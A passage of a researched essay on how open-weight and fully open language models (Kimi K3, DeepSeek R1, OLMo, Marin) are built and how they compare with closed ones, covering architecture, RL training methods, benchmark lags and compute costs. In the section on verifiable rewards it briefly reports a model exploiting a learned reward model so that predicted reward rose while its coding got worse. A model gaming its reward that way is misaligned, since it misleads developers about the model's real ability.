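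Suppose four tokens must each go to one of two experts. Expert A scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and expert B scores each of them 0.5, so A wins all four. A's margins over B are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering A's scores by the third-largest margin, 0.2, leaves A ahead on exactly two tokens. The older method would need about 100 updates to reach the same balance if it adjusted each expert's scores in fixed steps of 0.001. Su published the idea in a blog post in February 2026, much as he had published RoPE five years earlier, but this time he worked for a company that could try it on a huge model.

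Moonshot's engineers also changed the linear attention. The program handles text in blocks of 16 tokens, and within each block it has to divide by the product of the forgetting factors. In Kimi Linear a factor could be almost zero, so the result could be too large for the chip's 16-bit number format, and part of the calculation had to take a slower route. K3 keeps every factor above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Over 16 tokens the division then gives at most e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is below the format's limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸. According to Oratis's study notes on Kimi K3, the whole calculation can now use the chip's fast matrix units.

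According to Kimi's technical report, these changes, together with better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. If the 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals carries over, everything else contributed a factor of about two. That total combines outside ideas with the company's own, so it doesn't show how much the outside ideas contributed.

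### What DeepSeek gives away

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is the other main source of K3's design. It has published most of its methods along with its weights, and competitors quickly adopt them. In K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot replaced K3's 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, as Raschka describes. In those layers, a small learned component selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the model computes attention only over those, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text.

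DeepSeek had also worked on the problem that Attention Residuals address. Its V4 model widens the path between layers, while Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier outputs. Two companies with similar aims published different solutions, so some of the variety in open research comes from well-funded competitors.

Other developers now build on these results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents a model that uses Moonshot's linear attention in 36 of its 48 layers, along with Attention Residuals and DeepSeek's method of balancing experts. Its developer trained it on more than 17.5 trillion tokens, a serious investment in designs that competitors had released openly.

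### Who paid for K3

All this is good evidence that publishing speeds up research, since a company can start from its competitors' best designs, but much weaker evidence that scattered communities can build a frontier model. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that Moonshot's two latest funding rounds raised more than $1.2 billion and valued the company at $18 billion. If K3 was trained on only as much text as K2, 15.5 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 12,000 times as much as one of the university-led Gated DeltaNet runs of 2024. Reinforcement learning then used 51 million small virtual machines where the model could practise tasks.

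The company also supplied the staff. Zhang and colleagues, 59 people in all, tested the attention design at a smaller scale. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising GPU programs, so a company with a strong model can get more done with the engineers it has. Outsiders without such a model can now download K3, but Kimi recommends running it on at least 64 chips.

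Open-source communities helped in smaller ways. The Flash Linear Attention library includes K3's attention layer, and the vLLM project helped make K3 practical to serve. Moonshot in turn released six code repositories under permissive licences, though the weights have stricter terms.

### How far behind open-weight models are

People often judge open AI by how many months its best models trail the closed ones. Estimates for 2026 vary widely.

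| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Combined index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Score thresholds on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Score thresholds on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The first figure is from Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Scores on the index are uncertain. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

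K3 came out after that estimate but fits it. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), which uses Epoch's scores, lists K3 at 157.4. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, had 157.7 in Epoch's May data, so K3 arrived a little over four months after a closed model of about the same ability. The match is approximate because Epoch adjusts its scores slightly over time.

The two threshold figures come from a different method, applied to 17 benchmarks before K3 appeared. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such pairs, the gap was smallest around then and had grown since.

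Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. Private benchmarks make this harder, which probably explains why open-weight models do worse on them. But private benchmarks may overstate the gap between open and closed models. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty software can lower the scores. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so one of the closed models is more likely to cross a threshold by luck.

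Epoch's October 2026 cyber estimate covers only one kind of skill, which developers may hold back on purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A model like that can trail in cyber skills while keeping up in everything else.

K3.1 Pro was otherwise very strong. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training and reports a score of 65.7% on a hard coding test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on release day, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. The lag on that index had nearly vanished for the moment, although private tests might show a larger one.

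These figures don't measure how much open research contributes to the frontier. If a university publishes a better optimizer and every developer adopts it at once, all models improve but the lag stays the same. If the frontier labs adopt it first, the lag grows, even though the improvement came from open research. A short lag can also mean that open developers are good at learning from closed models.

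### Learning from a competitor's answers

The usual way to do that is distillation. When the teacher's weights are available, the student can learn to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A developer that can only buy access to a closed model usually gets just the text. The developer sends the model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to produce such answers.

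Moonshot openly used distillation between its own models. According to Oratis's notes, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions of K3 for different subjects and levels of effort. A single model then wrote its own answers and learned from the nine specialists' corrections.

Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, so developers rarely admit it, though some early cases, such as Vicuna, were public. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders cannot check its logs. DeepSeek has said that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but it did not add such text deliberately, by its account.

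The public evidence does not show how much this helped. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, or roughly a two-thousandth of the text K2 trained on. Post-training needs far less text than pretraining, so even that amount could teach a model a good deal about using tools or writing code. The closed labs may therefore deserve some of the credit for K3's abilities.

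### Do open weights slow the frontier?

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open weights slow the frontier by cutting the returns that pay for training. A lab pays for a training run in advance and earns the money back by charging more for access than the chips cost to run. Once a similar model is free to download, any company with enough chips can sell access to it without recovering the cost of training. If prices fall as a result, investors have less reason to pay for the next model. OpenAI sells closed models and would benefit if customers or governments turned against open ones. But it also signed Microsoft's statement in support of open weights that summer, so Ball was not simply repeating the company's position.

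Prices since K3 only partly support the argument. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis found that three days after the weights came out, no company selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter charged less. Competition had had little time to lower prices by then, and K3's size makes it expensive to run. In October Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Price pressure on the most expensive models may therefore come from other closed labs as much as from open weights.

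There are other reasons to doubt that open weights hold back the frontier. A lag of several months gives a lab time to sell its best model before a free one catches up. The threat of a free substitute could also make labs invest more, because a lab that stops improving will lose customers. Ball's mechanism is still plausible, especially if the lag shrinks to a few weeks and leaves labs little time to recover their costs. The outcome depends on how investors respond to falling prices, which is hard to observe. People who want slower progress, including many of the lab employees who asked for tools to pace it, might see a slowdown as a benefit.

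The argument is much weaker against publishing methods. Customers cannot use a paper on Attention Residuals in place of a model, and a competitor who uses the method still has to pay for a training run. Frontier labs can use the method too, and they gain more from a cheaper way to train than from the weights of a model weaker than their own.

Weights matter more to outside groups. The hobbyists who extended LLaMA's context window could not have done it with a paper alone. If Moonshot had published every method in K3 but withheld the weights, frontier labs would have lost very little, while universities would have lost a model to study. Few universities can afford to run a model that needs 64 chips, though, so the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, whose weights Moonshot also released, is probably more useful to most of them.

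## Reasoning models: outside groups work on what companies release

Much of the university research on released weights now concerns reasoning models. OpenAI showed how well such models could work when it released o1 in September 2024, but it kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model, which worked about as well. Outside groups had part of the idea before o1. After R1, they reproduced some of the results cheaply and found flaws in DeepSeek's formula. They nearly always started from a model that a company had pretrained.

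### Rewards that a program can check

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the technique its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run tests on code. Chatbot developers had mostly scored answers with a second network that predicts which ones people will like, but a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a run in which the predicted reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

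Training also needs a measure of how strongly to reinforce each answer. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r(i) is the reward for answer i. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 four times and gives 408, 398, 418 and 407. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers it for those in the other three. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the questions can't be too easy or too hard.

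A rule called clipping limits each update. At a common setting, it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the probability has changed by 20% in that direction. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point. The older method, PPO, trains another network of about the same size to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO does not need this second network.

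### From o1 to s1

Two university projects appeared in the same month as DeepSeek's R1. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1's method to a number game, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model on 1,000 examples.

| Model | Data for this stage | Compute for this stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI, September 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 74.4% on AIME 2024 |
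| Tülu 3, Ai2, November 2024 | 29,946 questions and instructions | 520 GPU-hours (8 billion parameters) to 11,776 (405 billion) | Largest model rose from 59.9% to 67.3% on MATH |
| R1, DeepSeek, January 2025 | About 146,000 prompts, plus 800,000 worked examples | 147,000 GPU-hours | 79.8% on AIME 2024 |
| TinyZero, Berkeley, January 2025 | Countdown puzzles | About $30 | Learned to check its own work in one game |
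| s1, Stanford and others, January 2025 | 1,000 examples | 7 GPU-hours | 56.7% on AIME 2024 |

AIME is a hard mathematics exam for American school students, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

The idea of learning from checked answers is older than o1. Lambert and colleagues call RLVR a simplified form of earlier methods. One of these, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever it had reached the right answer. Another group had already used reinforcement learning this way for mathematics. Ai2 extended it to instructions that a program can check and built it into a general recipe for post-training. But nobody outside the companies had shown that the method could produce very long reasoning and a large rise in scores. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model as R1, scored only 39.2% on AIME.

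Compute explains only part of the difference between Tülu 3 and R1. R1 used about 12 times as many GPU-hours as the largest Tülu run, but Ai2 also capped its 70-billion-parameter model's answers at 2,048 tokens during training and strongly penalised drift from the starting model. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens in a smaller experiment. In R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after 8,000 training steps. Ai2's settings probably left little room for such behaviour to develop.

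DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That cost excludes the base model, whose pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

TinyZero reproduced one effect of this training at small scale. The Berkeley group trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The group's published instructions use two GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the model learned to search for solutions and verify them. This made the effect cheap to study, but success at one game is weak evidence of general ability.

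The s1 model learned by distillation, without reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Choosing 1,000 at random worked much worse, while using all 59,000 brought little improvement. Training raised the score of their base model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024. They also devised a way to prolong the model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. This raised the score to 56.7%, a gain of only two of the test's 30 problems. Outsiders had found a very cheap way to copy reasoning, but it relied on examples from a model that Google had paid for.

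### Two flaws in DeepSeek's formula

Outside groups added more when they examined the training method. In a March 2025 paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore identified two biases in GRPO.

The first comes from averaging over the length of each answer. In the example above, a wrong answer of 100 tokens would get a push of −0.0058 per token, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens only −0.00058. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers too lightly, and the model's wrong answers grow longer. This bias may have caused some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek's models' answers during training, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

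The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If a model answers a question correctly once in 16 tries, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.24. If it answers correctly eight times, the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by these values gives the first question about twice the weight of the second. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In 27 hours on eight A100s, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score 43.3% on AIME 2024.

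They also found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's training had strengthened a behavior the model already had. Shared code can spread mistakes as easily as good ideas. Several popular open-source PPO programs contained the same length bias even before DeepSeek published GRPO.

DAPO, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, came out the same month and dealt with the length problem differently, dividing by the total length of all the answers so every token counts equally. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that this version became standard in common training software such as TRL. Since a large company was fixing the same fault at the same time, the Singapore group probably saved the field little time by fixing it.

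At least one company's paper credits this research. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, cites work by Yu, Liu and Hu as the basis for its changes to GRPO. Yu is DAPO's first author. The Liu citation most likely refers to the Singapore paper, because Mistral also stopped dividing by each group's standard deviation. Mistral took from DAPO a higher upper limit for clipping, which gives rare tokens more room to become common, and a mild penalty for answers that approach the maximum length. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their strongest models, so a lack of citations from them would not show that they ignored this research.

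### When random rewards work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Berkeley, reported a stranger result that cast doubt on many of the outside findings. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the rule for giving rewards between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

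| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a 50% probability) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random gave it no information about mathematics, but produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did not work on Llama or OLMo models, whose scores mostly stayed level or fell. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers was clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data. The other rewards changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

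One clue is that the Qwen model often solved problems by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. At the start, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If those rates had stayed the same, even a complete switch to code would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points, so something else must have improved too.

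In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far training can change a token's probability. Random rewards should push each token up as often as down, but a 20% limit favors common tokens. Training stops raising a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have to reach an impossible 108% before the limit applied. Downward pushes on that common token still stop at 72%. This imbalance strengthens whatever the model already does most, which for this Qwen model included a useful behavior.

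*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment but attributed the result to Qwen having already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, when researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a test Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third explanation is that random rewards help any model that is already strong enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can help even when the model has not seen the test problems. The review considers the question open.

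The low starting score is another problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official or standardised results, and argued that some had understated what the models could do before training. Liu and colleagues had given the Qwen model only the question, without the usual formatting, and measured 69.0% on the same benchmark before any of this training. After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8%. The test conditions differed slightly, but most of the apparent gain could have come from the model getting better at handling an awkward prompt.

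Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. Liu and colleagues inferred from the model's behaviour that it had trained on questions joined to their answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that the problems it used for training were new to Qwen, because they do not appear among the sources Alibaba lists. Checking that list is the best option available, but it provides much weaker evidence than the data would.

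Shao and colleagues name ten recent papers that relied mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they tried two of the proposed methods on other models, the gains often disappeared. Although many groups had explored different rewards, a peculiarity of one company's model could have produced all their gains. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control.

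Ai2's fully open models allow better experiments. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to different checkpoints (copies saved during development) of OLMo 2. One checkpoint changed more than another when both were given identical answers and rewards, so the starting model mattered. The experiment also used prompts made of random tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether those prompts came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

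### Private tasks and longer runs

These studies mostly used short, public questions. By 2026, leading developers were using RLVR for longer tasks inside environments, which are software where a model can act and a program can check the outcome. An environment might contain a faulty program with tests that a correct repair must pass, or an accounting system with books to balance.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that a few American labs pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and datasets. Companies close behind, many of them Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. This helps explain how open-weight developers keep up, but universities may be unable to afford even the discounted price. Lambert expects the problem to grow as training moves into law, accounting and healthcare, which have no public equivalent of the code on GitHub.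 The essay gives no prices, so the size of the barrier is unclear.

Even simple tasks take work to prepare. Mistral started with 699,000 maths problems and kept 38,000. It first trained a 24-billion-parameter model just to pick out problems of the right difficulty, because filtering with a weaker model would have removed hard problems as impossible. A group without a strong model would struggle to build such a set.

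Long runs are expensive too. The model must finish an answer before a program can score it, and Mistral found that the longest answers could take five times as long as the shortest. MiniMax's $534,700 reinforcement-learning run in 2025 used about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as Liu and colleagues' run, and Kimi K3 was trained in 51 million virtual machines. Shao and colleagues suspect that RLVR at the scale of open projects mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Few outside groups can afford to test whether much longer runs teach new ones.

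Some groups are building environments in public. Ai2 released the questions and checking code from Tülu 3. SWE-smith, a 2025 project led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, creates programming tasks by introducing bugs into existing software, and has produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 code repositories. The start-up Prime Intellect opened a hub in August 2025 where anyone can share environments. Frontier labs can also train on these tasks, so outsiders could contribute to the strongest models without paying for the long training runs.

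## BLOOM, OLMo and Marin: building whole models in public

Nearly all the university studies of reasoning began with a model that a company had pretrained, often on data it never disclosed. A few outside groups have instead trained large models from scratch and published the training text, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. These projects are among the most expensive that outside groups attempt, so they are a hard test of how much shortages of compute, data and talent limit those groups.

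### BLOOM and its volunteers

Hugging Face organised BigScience, a research workshop, in 2021 and 2022. Hundreds of its members built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer (*BLOOM*, 2022). The computer time was worth about €3 million. Members also assembled ROOTS, a training dataset in 46 human languages, at a time when most large models learned mainly from English.

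BLOOM was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, and its creators judged its performance competitive. But they trained it on only 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter. In the month training began, DeepMind researchers showed that about 20 tokens per parameter makes better use of the same compute. Seven months after BLOOM, Meta released LLaMA, which had fewer parameters and much more training text, and hobbyists mostly built on LLaMA instead. BLOOM was also awkward to run because its weights take up 352 GB at two bytes each, more than four of the largest A100 GPUs can hold.

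The members hoped their way of working would let "more people with different backgrounds" contribute to major advances. Ai2 and Marin kept the openness but rely mainly on paid staff.

### OLMo: strong for its size

Ai2 released its first OLMo model in February 2024 and a second generation that November, according to Lambert's timeline. Olmo 3 followed a year later, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* calls the larger version the best base model of its size and the first fully open reasoning model that big, but Lambert, who wrote the post, works at Ai2. The model was also much smaller than Kimi K2, which was released four months earlier with a trillion parameters.

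The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually open account of cost. From the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning version, Ai2 needed 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At least one of those days was lost to instability during the final reinforcement learning. The dollar figure leaves out salaries and any experiments before the run began. DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million by a similar calculation.

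In March 2026 Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some full attention with linear layers. It reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. This result covers only one benchmark, but the data and code are public, so another group with enough chips can repeat the comparison. Outside groups can't repeat the tests that Alibaba and Moonshot ran on their private data.

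Ai2's newest language models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, in which four-fifths of the layers are Gated DeltaNet. The largest was trained on less than half as many tokens as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and averaged about the same on Ai2's benchmarks, 56.5 compared with 56.7. Ai2 built the suite for researchers with modest hardware, not to compete with the strongest models.

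### Marin: an open laboratory notebook

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. The team records each experiment as an issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promises to publish everything, including "the mistakes", as it happens. Its first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google lent the project 512 TPU cores, and Marin 8B equalled or beat Meta's model on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The team improvised part of the training. Marin's retrospective describes how, on finding it had more time than expected, the team raised the learning rate again and carried on with new data.

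According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the next model had 32 billion parameters, and on most days one person kept the run going. Then the loss began to spike. Marin reports that people following the public run disagreed about how serious this was, and that some told the team the run was doomed. The team changed the attention layers partway through, moved to more reliable machines and finished the run. Hall concluded that one employee and borrowed chips couldn't take the project any further.

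Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that now employs ten people to work on it full time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang donated the chips for Marin's biggest run. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that pretraining was planned to take about 80 days on 768 of Nvidia's GB200s and finished on 5 November. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate Ai2 assumed for an older chip, 80 days would cost nearly $3 million.

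| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 |
| Marin 8B, 2025 | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Marin 32B, 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Marin Snowball, 2026 | 67 billion (2) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
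| Olmicro 2.7B, 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 9 × 10^22 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | 535 billion (23) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Marin's largest run has reached the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Google used to train PaLM in 2022, more than four years earlier. The same compute now produces a much better model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball used a tenth of Marin 32B's compute and beat it on the tests that Marin 32B was launched with. Some of that gain may come from better data.

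Feuer also estimates that Snowball, after post-training, is about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Those models trail the closed ones by several months. The 535-billion-parameter model might do better, but it had only just finished pretraining in early November.

Marin's big run was more a public test of other people's ideas at scale than an attempt at new ones. Many of its parts came from elsewhere. Dial lists a version of Muon, Jianlin Su's Quantile Balancing, the latent experts that Nvidia developed and a correction to attention much like the one behind the Yale students' speedrun record. The team had free chips only until a December deadline, and it had already trained two similar models without a single loss spike. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design.

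### What other developers can reuse

Datasets are the most widely shared product of these projects. Nvidia lists Ai2's Dolma and Dolmino, its own Nemotron-CC, and DCLM Baseline among the training data for Marin 8B. DCLM Baseline came from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a contest in choosing training data that Jeffrey Li and colleagues at universities and companies launched in June 2024. They supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text and had every entrant use the same training code, so that entrants could change only the data selection. Their own best method used a small classifier to score each page by how closely it resembled good explanations and answers, and kept roughly the top tenth. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data scored 64% on MMLU.

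Barnett's catalogue of the techniques behind Llama 3 attributes annealing on high-quality data to DCLM. Near the end of pretraining, the developer lowers the learning rate towards zero and switches to the best available text. But Meta had released its first Llama 3 models two months before DCLM appeared, so it may well have developed the method independently. DCLM gave everyone else a tested public version. Marin adopted a similar idea from Olmo 2, along with a way to judge a dataset using little compute, by running a short annealing phase on it and seeing whether the model improves.

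Intermediate checkpoints allow research that can't be done with finished weights alone. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares brain scans with ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, from 1 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion, to see when in training a resemblance to the brain's left hemisphere emerges. Its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. Olmicro comes with 1,707 checkpoints. Studies like this add to scientific understanding, but most don't directly improve the strongest models.

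Records of failures are more useful to someone planning a large run, and companies seldom publish theirs. In the month before launch, Dial's team ran the new chips as much as it could and checked the plots for anything odd. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the weights of the output layer collapse. One way of training the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, had looked safe, but when the team raised the learning rate by a fifth, the largest gradient spike rose from 6 to about 60 times the median. Long runs also failed without z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's raw output scores from growing too large. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* had recorded the same remedy for a related fault in the 8-billion-parameter model.

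Before a big run, the Marin team also predicts the final loss from much smaller models and publishes the prediction. Hall says Marin's scaling laws forecast the performance of models trained with 300 times more compute to within 0.2%. The two earlier mixture-of-experts runs came within 1% of their targets. If such forecasts keep working, a group with few chips can learn something about large models from small ones. But these forecasts cover a known recipe, and an unfamiliar architecture could behave differently at larger scale.

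Marin has attracted readers and advice more easily than people to do the work. According to Feuer, Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford, about two years after the project began. The three outside researchers, two at Berkeley and one at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, all worked on post-training, where one person can try an idea without reserving hundreds of chips.

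### How much compute is enough?

In *Meet our team* (Bushwick, 2026), Tim O'Donnell, an Open Athena engineer who had worked in academic groups, called the compute needed to train today's models "just really inaccessible" to all but perhaps the biggest academic laboratories. The gap between academic groups and frontier companies is at least as large in experiments as in finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

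Public programmes are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to OMAI, an Ai2-led project that builds open models for scientists. Over five years that is about $30 million a year. GeekWire reports that OMAI's computing cluster is now running, and in October 2026 Ai2 released training code for large mixture-of-experts models, so a bigger Olmo is possible. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) aims more broadly to give academics across the United States shared computers, data and models. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the NSF began in 2024 with a much smaller pilot.

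In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much as Marin's largest run. A 10^26 FLOP run would still be about 16 times larger.

In September 2026 the machine-learning researchers Dimitris Papailiopoulos and John Thickstun debated how much this matters. One argued that much basic research needs no large cluster, and the other replied that the cost of entry has still risen. The inventions in this field support the first point. FlashAttention needed eight chips, and a speedrun attempt costs less than a dollar. Ai2 can pretrain its smallest Olmicro model in about a day on one eight-GPU machine.

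Olmicro also illustrates the second point. The largest model in EleutherAI's Pythia suite, which researchers have used widely since 2023, took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train and scores around chance on MMLU. Olmicro's largest model took about four times as much compute. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the cost may not have grown fourfold, but repeating the work still requires 128 Nvidia B300s for a week.

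Persuading other people that an idea works also costs money. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) looks back on a Microsoft research group of about 50 people, whose work included the Muon variant Dion3. Langford helped set it up after concluding in 2023 that a clever idea from one researcher would arrive "late and unconvincing", because one person could not build a strong enough model to compare it with. Even this group, inside one of the world's richest companies, was often badly short of compute.

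### Websites close, and training tasks stay private

A fully open model needs data that its developer can publish. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study of 14,000 web domains by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that many sites had changed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away. Within a year, these changes had restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a standard public dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

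Access to web data has become more restricted since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The Apertus team went beyond the usual practice by removing pages from older crawls if the site had later opted out.

This has not yet stopped anyone from training a large open model. Marin gathered 20 trillion tokens of source data for its 2026 run, more than all of Llama 3.1's training text. Old crawls remain available, and developers add code, scientific papers and machine-written text. The loss will be more serious for recent material. A company can pay a newspaper for access, but a fully open project usually cannot republish what it licenses.

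Data for reinforcement learning is now the tighter constraint, and much of it is sold privately. Feuer found very little good public data. Marin had to build its own reinforcement learning system from open-source parts, and it produced more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball before releasing one. It has published a record of which version was trained from which, including the versions that got worse.

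### Where the people go

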